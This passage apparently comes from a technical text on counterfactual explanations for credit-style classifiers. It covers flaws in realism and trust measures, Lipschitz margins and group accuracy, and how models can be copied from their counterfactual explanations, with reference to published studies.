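Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021), in *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, compared evaluation measures on images generated by Wachter's search, a prototype-guided search and their own method, ECINN. They judged that ECINN made the most realistic changes and that the other two made faint changes like those of an adversarial attack. The faint changes scored better on distance alone because they stayed closer to the original images. On handwritten digits, the average distance was 16 for Wachter's search and 99 for ECINN. Several measures of realism also had faults.

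| Measure | How it works | How it misled |
|---|---|---|
| IM1 | Divides the reconstruction error of an autoencoder for the desired class by that of one for the original class | On faces, it scored all three methods between 0.98 and 1.03 and put Wachter's search first |
| IM2 | Compares reconstructions by an autoencoder for the desired class and one for all classes, relative to the size of the pixel values | It preferred an almost black image to a recognisable 8 |
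| Fréchet distance (FID) | Compares the averages and spread of network features in two sets of images | On digits, it preferred Wachter's faint changes to ECINN's |
| Oracle score | Checks whether a second classifier agrees about x' | The same images from Wachter's search scored 73% or 48%, depending on how the pixel values were scaled |

Using different pixel scales could even reverse a comparison. ECINN had a better IM2 score than the prototype-guided search whenever both used the same scale, but the prototype-guided search could have appeared better if one paper had scaled pixels from −0.5 to 0.5 and another from 0 to 1.

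Hvilshøj and colleagues recommend combining a measure of realism with the oracle score or with a measure of which other labels change. For example, adding makeup to a face should not change a classifier's prediction of whether the person is smiling. These two checks ranked ECINN first on both faces and digits. But ECINN explained its own invertible classifier, while the other two methods explained the same ordinary network, so the experiment is a better test of the measures than of the methods. An adversarial change that fools both the explained classifier and the oracle would still pass the oracle test.

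For tabular data, a catalogue from DFKI, a German research centre for artificial intelligence, lists kernel density, local outlier factor, isolation forests and distance to the nearest records. All have weaknesses. Kernel density spreads each record over a region, so a wide kernel hides small departures from the line. The local outlier factor can accept a point near an isolated record. Isolation forests separate points by splitting on one feature at a time, so they can miss an unusual combination of ordinary values.

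The distance to the nearest record depends on which records are included. The table shows this distance for the three endpoints from the bank example, assuming that customers are closely spaced along the line. It also shows a simple trust score, which is the distance to the nearest refused customer divided by the distance to the nearest approved one.

| Counterfactual | Nearest customer of either kind | Nearest approved customer | Trust score |
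|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| k = 1 | 0.82 | 1.95 | 0.42 |
| k = 10 | 0.14 | 2.52 | 0.06 |

Counting every customer ranks the sensitive classifier first, because its counterfactual has barely left the refused group. Counting only approved customers reverses the ranking. Neither version ranks k = 1 last, even though its endpoint is furthest from the line, so the bank also needs a measure of density.

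Automatic scores may be poor predictors of how people rate an explanation. Liedeker and colleagues asked 167 people to rate 85 counterfactuals and compared the ratings with seven automatic measures. Across the three datasets, only the trust score correlated significantly with overall ratings, at 0.31. The other correlations were all smaller than 0.1. Several measures correlated negatively with ratings on the mushroom dataset, while most correlated positively on the obesity dataset. Combining measures did not reliably help predict ratings. With 25 or 30 explanations per dataset, the study could detect only strong correlations within each dataset, but a measure would need a strong correlation to replace human ratings.

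### Signs of trouble

When scores are close to zero, the bound guarantees very little. If most held-out applicants score within 0.01 of the threshold on a 1-Lipschitz network, even a £100 change in income could reverse a decision. The cause may be a loss that does not reward margins, or layers that shrink distances too much. Sampled gradients help distinguish the two. If they are far shorter than 1, the layers are probably shrinking distances too much, and the boundary may be much further away than the scores suggest.

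Accuracy may also fall mainly in a small group. *When majority rules, minority loses* (2025) calculates overall accuracy as the average of each group's accuracy, weighted by group size. Suppose 500 of a bank's 10,000 test customers belong to a small group. If accuracy in that group falls by 20 percentage points and stays the same for everyone else, overall accuracy falls by only one point.

That paper studies ordinary gradient descent, so it doesn't show that Lipschitz limits cause such losses, though they plausibly could. If a group's good and bad risks are only 0.2 apart, a 1-Lipschitz score cannot give both a margin above 0.1, and training for a larger margin may reduce accuracy for that group to improve everyone else's scores. The bank should test enough people in each group to detect such a loss. With only 50 people in a group, a measured accuracy of 80% is uncertain by about 11 points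 in either direction.

Counterfactuals may also become too distant to act on. The bank can check what share of refused applicants could reach approval within, say, two years. That share can fall after retraining without indicating a fault, because the small changes that won approval from the sensitive classifier were not a sign of creditworthiness. But if people who later repay other loans also receive impossible targets, the boundary is probably too far out, and the bank should consider a smaller margin.

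### Copying a model from its counterfactuals

Each counterfactual reveals something about the decision boundary, so someone who collects enough of them can train a copy of the model. The original bank's whole rule can be recovered from its nearest counterfactual, £35,400 in income and £12,200 in savings. The changes of £5,400 in income and £7,200 in savings are in the ratio 3 to 4, so the weights are too, and the endpoint shows where the boundary lies. Otto, Kurtz and colleagues prove in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026) that one exact Euclidean counterfactual is enough to recover any linear classifier. With Manhattan distance, their method needs up to one more counterfactual than there are features, so up to three for the bank.

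*Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (Dissanayake and Dutta, 2024) found that neural networks with a smaller Lipschitz constant were easier to copy. The paper's theorem assumes that the copy and the original give the same probability at every counterfactual, and that every point on the original's boundary is within δ of a counterfactual. If the two models have Lipschitz constants γ and γ', their probabilities on that boundary differ by at most (γ + γ')·δ. For δ = 0.05 and two constants of 1, the limit is 0.1. For two constants of 10 it is 1, which is no restriction because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. The theorem therefore shows that a copy of a smooth model will be good under these assumptions, but it doesn't prove that a steep model is hard to copy.

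In the experiment, the attacker received counterfactuals only for refused inputs. The attacker trained the copy to give each counterfactual a probability of at least about 0.5, without penalising higher values. Dissanayake and Dutta varied the original model's Lipschitz constant by changing a penalty on its weights, and estimated the constant from the product of the layers' spectral norms. For the same number of queries, the copy tended to agree with the original less often when this product was larger.

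The penalty may also have simplified the decision boundary, which would make it easier to copy regardless of the network's true Lipschitz constant. Dissanayake and Dutta did not test networks that were 1-Lipschitz by design. The constant makes no difference for exact counterfactuals of a linear classifier, because rescaling the score doesn't move the boundary. A steep score doesn't protect a model from being copied either. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) shows how to reconstruct tree-based models perfectly from counterfactuals, even though the scores of these models have jumps.

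How closely a model can be copied also depends on the type of counterfactual. In a test on home-equity credit data with 100 queries, the copy made by Dissanayake and Dutta's attack matched 95% of the original model's decisions on test records when the attack used nearest counterfactuals, but 80% when it used those from the generator-based method C-CHVAE. *SoK* (2026), an overview of privacy attacks, reports that several varied counterfactuals for each input make copying easier, although variety also gives applicants more choice. A bank could limit how many explanations one person can request, but applicants can pool theirs. Dissanayake and Dutta point out that a copy could also help applicants by letting them check their chances privately before making a formal application that might lower their credit score.
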